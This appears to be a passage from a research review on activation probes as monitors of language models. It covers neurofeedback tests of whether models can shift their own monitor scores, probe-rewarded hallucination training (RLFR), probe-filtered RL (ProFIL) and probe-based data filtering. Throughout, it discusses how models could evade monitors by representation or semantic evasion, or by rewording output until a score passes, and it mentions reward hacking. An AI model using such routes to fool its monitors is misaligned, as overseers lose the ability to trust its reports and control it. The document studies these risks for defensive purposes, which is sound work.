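Susceptibility is how easily a subject's score moves, no matter who writes. Suppose the average effect is 4 points, a model's skill as a writer adds 7, and its susceptibility as a subject adds 1. The model should then move its own score by 12 points without using its access to its own activations. If it moved the score by 20, the extra 8 would be evidence that it had used that access.

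By turn 20, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own score 24 points in the instructed direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. The other three models stayed within one point of zero. These results don't show self-control, because Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model moved its own score more than expected by a statistically significant margin. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B could not move any model's score, including Gemma's and Qwen's. The size of the effect depended mainly on which model was writing, so the successful models had learned from the feedback which sentences scored high or low, even for scores meant to be obscure.

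Whoever runs a monitor needs to respond differently to a change in text than to a change in activations. Training the probe on better examples can help if new wording triggers errors the probe already had. But if the score falls while the text stays the same, the activations have become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

To test whether models could change their activations without changing their text, Baldelli and colleagues inserted the same sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns. They tested ten models with 9 to 32 billion parameters on 40 sentences. They measured the gap in score change between sessions where the model was told to raise the score and sessions where it was told to lower it, after subtracting the change seen with random scores. If the first instruction adds 1 point and the second removes 0.8, the gap is 1.8. If both add 1 point, the gap is zero,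 because the model is reacting to the feedback but not following the instruction.

Three of the ten models showed small but consistent control over the score. Qwen3.5-27B had the widest gap, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. No other model's gap exceeded 0.2 points in either direction. The two Qwen models showed the effect within a few turns and kept it. Gemma's emerged only near the end, and only when the instructions explained how the score was computed. Qwen3.5-27B's gap amounts to an average of 0.9 points in each direction, compared with 11 when it could choose its own sentences. Gemma was the best writer but had the weakest control of the three, which suggests that the two abilities are largely separate.

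When the researchers used the scores of six activation monitors as feedback instead, no model learned to lower them on average, though one could raise them slightly. The scores drifted by tens of points over a session in which the model repeated one sentence, whether the feedback was real or random. For anyone running a monitor over long conversations, this drift is a bigger concern than the slight control the experiment found.

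### Control without a score

Models can also change their activations on instruction, without feedback. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by instructing Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The word was more strongly present in the activations when the models were told to think about it. A July 2026 replication, *internal state control is a general property of llms*, found the same difference in 14 open models, from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. Because even the smallest models show the difference, the paper suggests a simple mechanism that doesn't involve self-monitoring, in which the instruction marks the word as worth attending to.

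Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, turned this into a benchmark and ran it on 25 open models with up to 744 billion parameters. Nearly all of them could strengthen a named concept, such as bread, and most could set its strength on a scale from 1 to 4. None could confine the change to a particular layer. When told not to think about the concept, most models only lowered its strength to the level measured when the prompt didn't mention it.

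In these simple tests, monitors usually detected the strengthened concept and usually missed the suppressed one. The October result appears to conflict with this, possibly because the tasks differ. A neutral sentence about a crowded bus contains nothing about bread, so a bread detector may be correct to give it a low score. The test cannot distinguish a model that hides the concept from one that is not representing it. In Baldelli and colleagues' monitor test, the property belonged to the sentence itself, such as being false, and the models could not lower the score. In the July replication, instructions likewise failed to lower a deception probe's score in two Qwen3 models.

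It is unclear whether this kind of control is increasing. Kowalski and colleagues combine six measures into one score between 0 and 1. In two Olmo models, whose developers publish intermediate versions, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training aimed to increase it. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest score, 0.54, and within most model families the newer versions scored lower.

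### How the channel could widen

For now, a model that sees its scores mainly learns which text scores high and which scores low. Thirty whole-number scores could carry about 200 bits of information, but when the sentence was fixed, the best model used them to produce a gap of less than two points. The practical risk is in systems where an agent sees a score and can keep rewording its output until the score is acceptable. Developers can remove that risk by keeping scores out of the model's context.

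The evidence for a wider channel would be stronger if a model moved its own score much further than an equally skilled outside writer could, or if a monitor's score on a fixed sentence showed a lasting drop, large enough to bring flagged text below the alarm threshold. Kowalski and colleagues would also treat precise timing or control of a chosen layer as a warning that current monitors may not remain reliable. They recommend measuring activation control in every new generation of models.

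Researchers could also train such abilities into a model deliberately. They already train models to report their internal states, hoping to make the models easier to audit. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to give correct reports without using the internal signal they are supposed to describe. When the experimenters altered the signal directly, the reports mostly did not change to match. Adding such alterations to the training fixed most of the problem. A model trained this way would actually use its activations when reporting on them. Nobody has yet shown whether that would also help it change its activations in response to a score.

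The neurofeedback results also come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models could behave differently. Their developers could check this with little compute, because the model generates no text in the fixed-sentence test and the main computation is reading the activations once per turn.

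## A probe that prompts corrections and rewards them: hallucination training at Goodfire

In February 2026 Goodfire published a method that prompts a model to correct false claims and rewards good corrections, which Prasad and colleagues call Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR). They applied it to hallucinations, which are false claims stated as fact, in Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. In a company post, Prasad and colleagues present RLFR as the first work from a wider and controversial programme of using interpretability to guide training.

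### Four probes

The researchers gave Gemma about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and biography, and asked for as many names, dates and numbers as possible. Google's larger model Gemini 2.5 Pro then split the answers into about five million claims and checked them with web search. It found no support for 23% of them, or about 15 claims per answer.

Two probes learned to imitate this checking. One reads the activations token by token and marks where each factual claim begins and ends. The other reads the activations across a marked claim, estimates the probability that the claim is false, and flags the claim if that probability is at least 0.7. Its AUROC on validation data was 0.94.

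Two more probes score how the model responds to a flag. To train them, the researchers told the original Gemma about each of its unsupported claims. It defended 39% of them, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Gemini judged only 15% of the corrections successful, mostly because the new claim was also wrong, but it approved 69% of the retractions. One probe learned to predict Gemini's verdict on corrections and the other its verdict on retractions.

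Asking Gemma to grade its own replies works less well than using the probes. In one test, the original model wrote 256 replies to each flagged claim, and either the probes or Gemma's written ratings were used to select one. The replies selected with the probes properly corrected or retracted 34% of the false claims, compared with 22% for those selected with Gemma's ratings. Gemma's activations therefore contain information about its replies that its ratings don't reflect.

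### The request in context

When the detector flags a claim, the software opens a separate context. The prompt there describes the model as a fact checker reviewing a student's answer, in which another grader has flagged one claim as possibly false. The model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, then writes a short passage that continues the answer, usually starting with a phrase like "actually, let me check that". In the "inline" version, the software leaves the false claim in the answer and inserts the correction or retraction after it, and the model continues from there.

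This channel reveals little about the detector. The model learns which claim was flagged, but it sees no score or threshold, and nothing in the prompt mentions a probe. When it resumes the main answer, it sees the inserted passage but no longer sees the request. Those passages still show where the detector flagged claims. In a typical answer by the trained model, the detector flags about six of 59 claims, which gives at most 28 bits of information, compared with the roughly 200 bits that thirty turns of neurofeedback could supply.

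### The reward

During training the model writes 32 replies to each flagged claim. A correction earns the correction probe's estimate that it is right, limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. If it is less specific than the original claim, it can earn no more than 0.65. Retractions are easier to write, so the researchers pay less for them:

retraction reward = 0.65 × (probe score − λ)

The software limits the part in brackets to the same range, from 0.1 to 0.95. The number λ starts at zero and changes with each update to hold retractions at about 40% of replies:

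new λ = λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

If 60% of the replies are retractions, λ rises by 0.04 and the reward for retracting falls slightly. Early in training, the model did retract too often. After 60 updates, it properly retracted half of the false claims that the detector caught and fixed only 3%. By update 96 it retracted 21% and fixed 10%, and when training ended at update 360 it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

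The frozen original Gemma also judges the text of each reply. Unreadable replies receive a reward of −0.2. Replies that are vague, mention "the student" or "the grader", or maintain the claim receive zero.

Suppose the model writes a correction that the probe scores at 0.6, a retraction that it scores at 0.9 while λ is 0.1, and a reply that maintains the claim. The rewards are 0.6, 0.52 and 0, with a mean of 0.37. Training then favours the correction and the retraction and discourages maintaining the claim, even if the claim was true, because no part of the reward checks whether the flag was justified.

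Before training, when the detector wrongly flagged a true claim, Gemma defended it in 29% to 43% of cases. After training, it almost never did. Conceding has the higher expected reward, since nearly nine in ten flags are correct and even a poor correction earns at least 0.1. But in use, the model withdraws or alters a true claim after almost every false alarm.

The reward carries far more information about the probes than the request does. Grades for about 11.8 million replies shape the model's weights over 360 updates, though the grades never appear in the model's input.

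All of this information is about the two grading probes, which read a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The detector's score is not part of the reward. The reward also applies only to the short reply, so the training objective does not favour long answers that avoid flags.

### Where the 58% comes from

In its strongest version, the system samples 32 replies to each flag and uses the grading probes to select one. The number of false claims then falls by 58%. The paper's detailed results, averaged over three training runs, show how this breaks down for a single answer:

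| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no corrections inserted | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| After counting claims that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13% |

For the last row, the researchers subtract the 3.1 false claims that the model properly corrects or retracts, then add 0.9 for the true claims that it wrongly retracts or changes.

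The largest part, 35%, comes from the effect of corrections on the text that follows them. Prasad and colleagues suggest that an early correction stops the model from building on its error and may make it more careful in general. The model also makes fewer claims per answer, down from about 63 to 59, but that explains little of the fall, since the share of claims that are false drops from 25% to 16%.

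A developer can get more than half of the headline result by using the detector without changing the model's weights. When the original Gemma wrote the corrections, the reduction from context was 24.9%, and the total reduction was about 31%.

Inserted text can also make answers worse. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the trained model corrected one error about the case but later wrote that it had never heard of it. For the rest of the answer, it kept discussing the case and then retracting what it had written. About 3% of answers went wrong in this way.

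The 10% reduction without inserted corrections is a side effect, since training rewarded only the replies to flags. The model made as many claims as before, so the reduction did not come from saying less, and Gemini chose the trained model's answers in 50.9% of blind comparisons. Most standard benchmark scores barely changed, though MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

All these figures depend on Gemini's judgments, and Gemini also labeled the data used to train the probes. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will have learned the same mistake and the evaluation will count it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to limit this risk.

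Cost is the main argument for using probes. Over the first 300 updates, Gemini would have had to grade 9.8 million replies. At $35 per thousand searches, the search fees alone would have come to $344,064. Prasad and colleagues spent $3,818 on computing the rewards with probes, about a ninetieth as much, but that excludes the labelling the probes needed first. At the same price per search, checking five million claims twice in batches of ten and grading 660,000 replies would cost about $58,000. With labelling included, the probes cost a little under a fifth as much as Gemini for a single training run, and less per run if developers reuse them.

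### Whether the probes still work after training

In use, the detector has to read the trained model's activations, so the researchers tested it on that model, with the threshold still at 0.7. With corrections left out of the text, it caught 61% of false claims, compared with 62% on the original model, and 88% of its flags were correct. With corrections inserted, it caught 56%, again compared with 62% on the original model. This drop could mean that the activations had shifted, or only that the remaining false claims were harder to detect. Measuring representation drift on identical text would distinguish the two explanations.

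For the grading probes, the researchers did compare activations from both models on the same replies. They had the probes choose the best of 32 replies using the trained model's activations, and again using the original's. The chosen replies fixed 23% of the detected false claims either way, and properly retracted 32% or 33%. The ranking of replies thus survived training, but a ranking can survive even when every score falls. If training lowered two scores from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.4, the probes would still choose the same reply, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would miss both.

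In the company post, Prasad and colleagues conclude that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing representations, but the experiment does not quite test that. Because the reward came from a frozen copy, the model had nothing to gain from changing its own activations, so the result shows only that they did not drift much as a side effect. When Wong and colleagues penalised a model through a probe on its own activations, the model did learn representation evasion. Only a controlled comparison of probes reading a frozen copy and probes reading the model being trained can settle how much the frozen copy contributed.

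A frozen copy also leaves semantic evasion possible. Gemini, which checked the facts independently of the probes' scores, also found the replies much improved, which is evidence that such evasion did not occur here. The share of detected false claims that the model properly corrected or retracted rose from 17% to 52%, even with a single reply per flag. Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation could change this, and the company post calls the result "only a first data point".

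### Does a flag help a model correct itself in general?

RLFR gives the model credit for retracting a claim it cannot correct. Mathematics and programming tasks usually give no credit for a retraction, because the model has to produce the right answer. These tasks therefore show more clearly whether a warning helps a model repair its work.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models worked through math problems step by step and wrote down their confidence after each step. Their stated confidence gave almost no warning of errors, still averaging 95% or more at the first wrong step. Theron then cut solutions off just after that step, replaced the stated confidence with 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. Theron made up these numbers rather than taking them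 from a probe, so the experiment measures how models respond to doubt regardless of its source.

Models given the low number reached the right answer more often. But when Theron inserted the same doubt after a correct step, they often abandoned sound reasoning:

| Model | Gain when the step was wrong (points) | Loss when the step was correct (points) | Share of warnings that must be right to break even |
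|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 | 3.5 | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 | 18.1 | 45% |

The last column follows from the other two:

break-even share = loss / (gain + loss)

For Llama this is 13.0 / 23.2, or 56%. Telling the models to re-examine their work whenever confidence fell below 50% widened the range across models, with Phi-4 lowest at 21% and Mistral highest at 81%. This instruction also produced the largest loss on correct steps, 22.8 points for Llama.

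Goodfire's detector, with more than 85% of its flags correct, would clear all of these thresholds if it did as well on mathematics. But a monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 5% per step, a solution with five correct steps has only a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of avoiding one. Theron also placed the warning exactly at the first error, which a real probe would often miss.

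Acting on a weak probe can reduce accuracy, as Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) found for code in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*. Their probe read a model's activations near the end of a program and estimated the model's uncertainty. If the estimate was too high, the software had the model write the program again, up to a limit of five attempts. The model never saw the score. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points in five of six combinations of model and benchmark. The first attempt used the most probable token at each step, while later attempts sampled tokens at random, so a false alarm often replaced a correct program with a worse one.

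These results come from three models with at most 3 billion parameters. One of the two benchmarks had only 31 problems, so a 3-point drop there means one extra failure. Rerunning programs that failed their tests, by contrast, improved accuracy in every case, by 6 to 26 points. That comparison favors the tests, because success was defined as passing them. Rakasi and colleagues suggest using probes, which take little compute, to decide when to run the tests.

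A model may fail to correct its errors even when a probe detects them accurately. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a linear probe that separated right from wrong mathematical solutions with an AUROC of 0.95 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Having the model revise every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points, and using the probe to choose between the original and the revision restored the original accuracy. When the researchers requested revisions only for solutions they knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 point. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right, show the same pattern. In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026), probes located wrong entries in puzzles, but masking an entry and predicting it again in the same context rarely fixed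 it.

Theron's gains may be larger because the warning pointed to the exact step that went wrong, and because the model solved the problems on some attempts and failed on others. A model told only that its solution is wrong has to find the error first, and may then repeat it.

Results are slightly more hopeful for factual recall, the task closest to Goodfire's. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions, asked whether each was correct, and then requested a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% with no outside hint. A probe also weakly predicted which changes to a wrong answer would succeed (AUROC 0.61), while the model's stated confidence and token probabilities did no better than chance. A system could use such a probe to request a correction only when the model seems to know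 the right answer, and a retraction otherwise.

### When corrections become training data

A request to recheck a claim gains a lasting effect if developers save the successful corrections and train a later model to imitate them.

Prasad and colleagues tried this with ordinary fine-tuning. They trained the original Gemma on corrections and retractions collected for the grading probes. The reported number of training steps implies about 176,400 examples, which matches the number that Gemini had judged successful. In the single run they evaluated, the resulting model responded better to flags. With corrections inserted, the total reduction in false claims was 39.4%, compared with about 31% for the original model. Without inserted corrections, it made as many false claims as the original.

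Gemini selected those examples by checking facts on the web. A developer could save money by letting the grading probe select them instead, but the probe's errors would then enter the training data. Suppose the model writes 100 corrections and 15 are right, which is close to the original Gemma's rate. If the probe approves 12 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones, 43% of the new training set is wrong. Those nine are also the kind of error that the probe overrates, so imitating them makes semantic evasion more likely.

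Keeping only whole answers that raise no flags would still leave in the false claims that the detector misses, which are about six of every 16 in the trained model's ordinary answers.

The effect also depends on which words the model is trained to imitate. An inline answer contains a false claim followed by its correction, so a model trained on the full text learns to produce both. Developers can avoid this by training only on the correction or by rewriting the answer to leave out the error. If they remove the request for a correction from the training text, the model may learn to correct itself without being prompted. The detector's outputs would then have shaped the model's behaviour even in unmonitored conversations.

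Prompted corrections are hard to recognise afterwards because RLFR gives no reward to replies that mention the grader, so the corrections read as if the model had noticed its own mistake. Developers who want to keep a monitor's verdicts out of later training have to record, as the software inserts each passage, whether the monitor prompted it.

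## Training only on the answers a probe lets through: the ProFIL experiments

Reasoning models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer, restating the derivation, checking it again or presenting it under new headings. In May 2026 Parekh and Goyal published Probe-Filtered Reinforcement Learning (ProFIL), a method for training models to stop doing this. Goodfire's method rewards the model according to a probe's score, whereas ProFIL uses the score only to decide which of its own answers the model may learn from.

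### Labelling the padding

The probe needs examples of padding to learn from, and Parekh and Goyal produced them without human annotators. They cut each piece of reasoning off after every step, appended an instruction to stop and give a final answer, and let the model write up to 64 more tokens. The first step at which this forced answer is correct is the commitment point. All later steps count as padding. If a solution has T steps and the commitment point is step c, then

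share of padding = (T − c) / (T − 1)

If there are six steps and the forced answer is correct after the second, the share is 4/5. For programming problems, the researchers ran the forced code and accepted it if it passed more than half of the test cases. For tool use, they compared the tool's name and arguments with the reference.

Because the commitment point requires a correct answer, a step that moves the model from a wrong answer to the right one is not labelled as padding. In one maths problem, about how far outside a dragon's reach a character can stand, the model would have answered 1,200 feet after its first step and 200 feet, the right answer, after its second. Only the third step, which restates the answer, counts as padding.

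The labels can also be wrong. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and any real reasoning after a lucky guess would count as padding, as would a sensible check of a correct result. An answer that never becomes correct has no commitment point and gets a padding share of zero, even if the model repeats itself for pages.

For each of four tasks, the researchers trained a small attention probe on these labels, using activations from two layers of the original model. The AUROC on held-out text ranged from 0.924 for school maths to 0.991 for general knowledge. They then kept the probe fixed throughout reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of the original model processes each rollout, and the probe estimates the probability that each step is padding. The rollout's score is the average of these probabilities. The model in training never receives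 the score or the forced-answer instruction. The extra pass takes about 319 milliseconds for a programming answer, compared with about 533 for the training computation on a similar amount of text.

### The filtering rule

A rollout passes the filter if its score is below a threshold, which was 0.2 for programming and 0.5 for the other tasks. Otherwise the software changes two numbers:

filtered reward = reward if the rollout passes, otherwise 0

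advantage = (filtered reward − group mean) / group standard deviation if the rollout passes, otherwise 0

The mean and standard deviation cover the whole group, including the rewards the filter set to zero. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, four of them correct, and the probe flags two of the correct ones. The filtered rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct answer that passes the filter has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73. The table compares this advantage with two alternatives, assuming the wrong answers all pass the filter.

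| Kind of answer | Number | Advantage with no filter | Advantage if flagged answers are dropped | Advantage under ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, passed | 2 | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| Correct, flagged | 2 | +1.00 | none | 0 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.58 |

ProFIL counts the flagged answers as failures in the group average, which gives two successes among eight answers. Dropping them would leave two among six. Because counting them lowers the average, training reinforces each success more strongly.

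If ProFIL changed only the reward, the flagged answers would have an advantage of −0.58, like the wrong ones, and training would make them less likely. ProFIL prevents this by also setting the advantage of every flagged answer to zero, so training doesn't make flagged wrong answers less likely either. If the probe flags every correct answer in a group, all the filtered rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

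Training never directly lowers the probability of flagged answers, but it still favours text that the probe passes. Suppose the model answers a question correctly all eight times and the probe flags four of the answers. Without a filter, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing. Under ProFIL, the four answers that pass have an advantage of +1 and the flagged ones have zero, so training makes answers like the first four more probable. Since probabilities add up to one, answers like the other four become less probable. The task reward is the same for all eight, so this shift comes entirely from the probe. Fel and colleagues split the gradient into two terms, and ProFIL works only through the text term.

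### Results on four tasks

The experiments used two small versions of DeepSeek-R1. An 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama was used for maths and programming, and a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen for the other tasks. Each filtered run had a matching run without the filter. Parekh and Goyal measured padding afterwards with the same probe but a stricter cutoff, counting an answer as padded if it scored at least 0.9. For tool use, the padding figure is the average share of planning blocks above that cutoff. The accuracies below are for the finished models when they write the most probable token at each step.

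| Task | Padded, no filter | Padded, ProFIL | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, ProFIL | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% | −19% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% | −4% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% | −18% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% | +5% |

The paper reports that padding fell by 11% to 100%, but the percentages for maths and general knowledge are based on only a few answers. In maths, padded answers fell from three out of 500 to none, which is the 100% reduction. In general knowledge, they fell from eight to four, and at a cutoff of 0.5 the rate was 1.8% with or without the filter. Programming is the only task where the fall clearly exceeds the statistical uncertainty. The share of programming answers scoring at least 0.2 fell from 42%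 to 27%, so the trained model still produced a good deal of text that the training filter was meant to exclude.

Programming is also the task where the filter may have reduced accuracy. The paper's main results table gives each run's highest accuracy at any check during training, 30% without the filter and 37% with it, but the highest of several noisy checks partly reflects luck. By the end of training, the model trained without the filter solved 28 of the 131 test problems and the model trained with it solved 24 (21.4% and 18.3% in the table above). A difference of four problems could easily be chance, especially with one training run per condition, so the experiment does not establish a gain or a loss.

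A plausible cause of any loss, however, is that a filter against padding discards many of the few correct answers the model could learn from. The unfiltered programming model was right on about 33% of the most padded third of its answers, but only about 9% of the least padded third. At one checkpoint with an accuracy of 11%, a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 59% of the answers, and the stricter threshold of 0.2 would have removed at least as many.

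### Checks on the result

Using the training probe to measure success is circular, because the measured padding rate would also fall if the model had learned to pad its answers in a style the probe misjudges. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge this problem and report several further checks.

The most direct check used GPT-4.1 as a judge. It read 100 programming answers from each model, using a written description of padding and without seeing the probe's scores. It judged 49% of the unfiltered model's answers to be free of padding, compared with 73% of the ProFIL model's, a difference well outside the statistical uncertainty.

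A second judge compared pairs of answers, one from each model, and chose the one with more padding for its length. It chose the unfiltered model's answer in 71% of pairs for maths, 72% for tool use, 58% for general knowledge and 57% for programming. A result of 50% would mean no difference. Both judges' results support the claim that padding fell, but, oddly, the second judge's results differ from the probe's on where it fell most. The judge's choices indicate a large improvement in maths, where the probe had detected almost nothing to remove, and a small one in programming, where the probe had measured the largest fall in percentage points.

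The wording of the answers does not rule out some semantic evasion. In the unfiltered programming model, 72% of heavily padded answers restarted a finished derivation under a heading such as "Approach" or "Solution", compared with 3% of unpadded answers. None of the ProFIL model's answers did so. The model may have stopped repeating itself, or it may have dropped a cue that the probe relied on and kept repeating itself in plainer form. GPT-4.1's verdict makes it unlikely that semantic evasion explains the whole change.

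Another possibility is that the filter simply favours short answers. To test this, the researchers ran ordinary GRPO on the programming task with a penalty for length:

reward = result of the tests − 0.000025 × number of characters

For an answer of average length, about 12,400 characters, the penalty is 0.31. The penalty shortened the reasoning by 8%, twice as much as ProFIL did, but the share of padded answers rose from 26.7% to 37.4%. The second judge saw no difference from the unfiltered model, choosing it as the more padded in 51% of pairs. A model can satisfy a length penalty by cutting useful steps and keeping the padding. When answers were grouped into fifths by length, ProFIL's model had less padding than the unfiltered one in every group.

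The researchers also checked whether the probe was still accurate. They made new forced-answer labels for the programming answers and scored the same text with the original probe, using the frozen copy. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 throughout training for the unfiltered model, the length-penalty model and the ProFIL model. A perfect score is surprising because the probe had reached only 0.928 on held-out text before training. Ranking whole answers may be easier than ranking single steps, particularly when most answers score either very low or very high.

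If the perfect AUROC is accurate, it is good evidence against semantic evasion in programming, because padded answers that the probe missed would have lowered it. It doesn't show whether representation evasion occurred, because a test on the frozen copy would give the same result however much the live model's activations had changed.

In a further test, the researchers trained a new probe on the live, updated model. It measured a fall in padding from 29.0% to 6.9%, close to the original probe's 26.7% and 7.6%, so a refitted probe could still read the information after training. But a monitor already in use would be the original probe reading the live model's activations, and neither test covers that combination.

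They also compared ProFIL with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model writes, without changing the weights. Steering gave padding rates of 9% to 10%, slightly above ProFIL's 7.6%. But the unsteered model in this comparison was already at 8%, so we can learn little from these results about how well steering can remove padding.

The frozen copy is also less distinctive than the paper suggests. Goodfire's RLFR takes its rewards from a frozen copy too, as Prasad and colleagues state in their paper. Parekh and Goyal contrast their method with RLFR, which they describe as reading "the changing policy", meaning the model in training. The two methods differ in how they use the score, so comparing their results cannot show how much the frozen copy contributes.

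### Filtering once and filtering repeatedly

In ProFIL, the model writes new answers after every update, and the filter's earlier decisions influence those answers. Developers more commonly filter a fixed dataset once, before training starts, so the model's later behavior can't add to the filter's mistakes.

Suppose 82 answers pass a filter, 80 of them good and two bad in a way the probe misses. A developer who trains on this set has 2.4% bad data. Now suppose the model writes a new batch after each round of training, and these bad answers earn the task reward twice as often as good ones, so their number doubles relative to the good ones each round. After five rounds, there are 64 bad answers for every 80 good ones, or 44% of the total. After ten rounds, 96% are bad. By then, most of what the model writes is text the probe misclassifies, even though the probe's output for any given text has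 not changed.

The share of bad answers grows only if they earn the reward more often than good ones. If both earned it equally often, the share would stay at 2.4% in every round. Padding is close to this case, since the check on the final answer gives the same reward whether or not the model keeps writing. Padded programming answers were right more often, but that comparison is across different problems, whereas GRPO compares only answers to the same problem. The model may pad more on problems it finds easy.

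ProFIL is therefore a mild test of repeated filtering. Cheating on a programming test is a harder case because it earns a reward that an honest attempt might not. In that setting, Wong and colleagues found that monitors that supply more learning signal suppress cheating better but are evaded more often.

### Filtering datasets by internal representations

In 2026, several research groups used models' internal states to filter training data once, before training. Their results show what a filter can achieve without the feedback loop, although most of the experiments were not designed to test whether a probe still works after training.

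The largest intervention was in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They labelled a sample of tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which people can describe in words. They then trained a linear probe on a small separate model to label the whole collection with little computation. Removing individual tokens worked much better than removing whole documents. The largest model trained with token removal, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents instead gave a figure of about 1/30.

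Rathi and Radford fitted a new linear probe to each trained model's activations to tell medical tokens from others. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. They had a different task from the original filter, which could not have degraded because it reads a separate model that the training does not change.

In a second test, probes on the filtered models did poorly at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A model that has learned little about a subject may not represent the distinctions within it. Filtering could therefore make a fine-grained monitor harder to build, even though the training doesn't reward evasion.

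One-off filtering is still sensitive to the classifier's errors. When the researchers deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, but this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, filtered the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning. Their simplest method scores each training example by the dot product of its activations with a direction that corresponds to an "evil" persona. They applied it to a public collection of conversations, about 2–3% of them toxic, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on the 5% of examples that scored as safest. A language-model judge gave this model an evil score of 0.8, compared with about 2.3 for a model trained on everything, and both models scored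 67 on an instruction-following test. The method took 57 seconds per thousand examples, a twentieth of the time a more thorough gradient-based method needed. But it was less reliable when the training data looked unlike the behaviour of interest. In a set of school maths problems with wrong solutions, which can also make a model behave badly in general, it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples.

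Preference data allows a similar comparison. Each pair contains a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt, and training moves the model towards the preferred one. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied the 378,341 pairs used to train OLMo 2, an open model that had picked up a habit of complying with certain harmful requests. For each pair, they subtracted the activations of the rejected reply from those of the preferred one to find the direction in which the pair would push the model. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly they pushed towards that habit. Some of the highest-ranked pairs were mislabelled, with a harmful reply preferred to a refusal. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful replies by 63%, while swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs reduced them by 78%. The ranking cost about $30, compared with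 $500 for a language-model judge.

Both groups read activations from a model before it was retrained, much as ProFIL reads a frozen copy, and they measured success by how the retrained models behaved. Developers want a filter to reduce bad behaviour, but a reduction does not show whether the same direction would still work as a monitor on the retrained model.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) ranks training examples by gradients, so there is no probe to test again, although Fel and colleagues list it among studies that filter data with internal features. The method estimates how much each example contributes to a behaviour by comparing the weight changes the example would cause with those that would strengthen the behaviour. The researchers trained a model on bad career advice, which made 45% of its answers to unrelated questions harmful or otherwise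 misaligned. Leaving out the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to 40%, while leaving out the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Leaving out a random fifth made hardly any difference.

In the same study, a text classifier called WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, while the influence scores reached only 0.917. Yet filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much. AUROC alone is therefore not enough for choosing a probe as a filter, because it measures how well a classifier recognises bad examples, and some bad examples affect the model far more than others.

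Filtering each model's data once can also amount to repeated filtering when models write the training data for their successors. If a developer filters one model's output with a probe, trains the next model on what passes, and repeats this for each generation, behavior the probe misses can spread as it does within a single reinforcement learning run, only more slowly. The developer could check for this between generations using fresh labels from a source other than the probe, such as forced answers or an outside judge.

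## Penalty or filter: reward hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model

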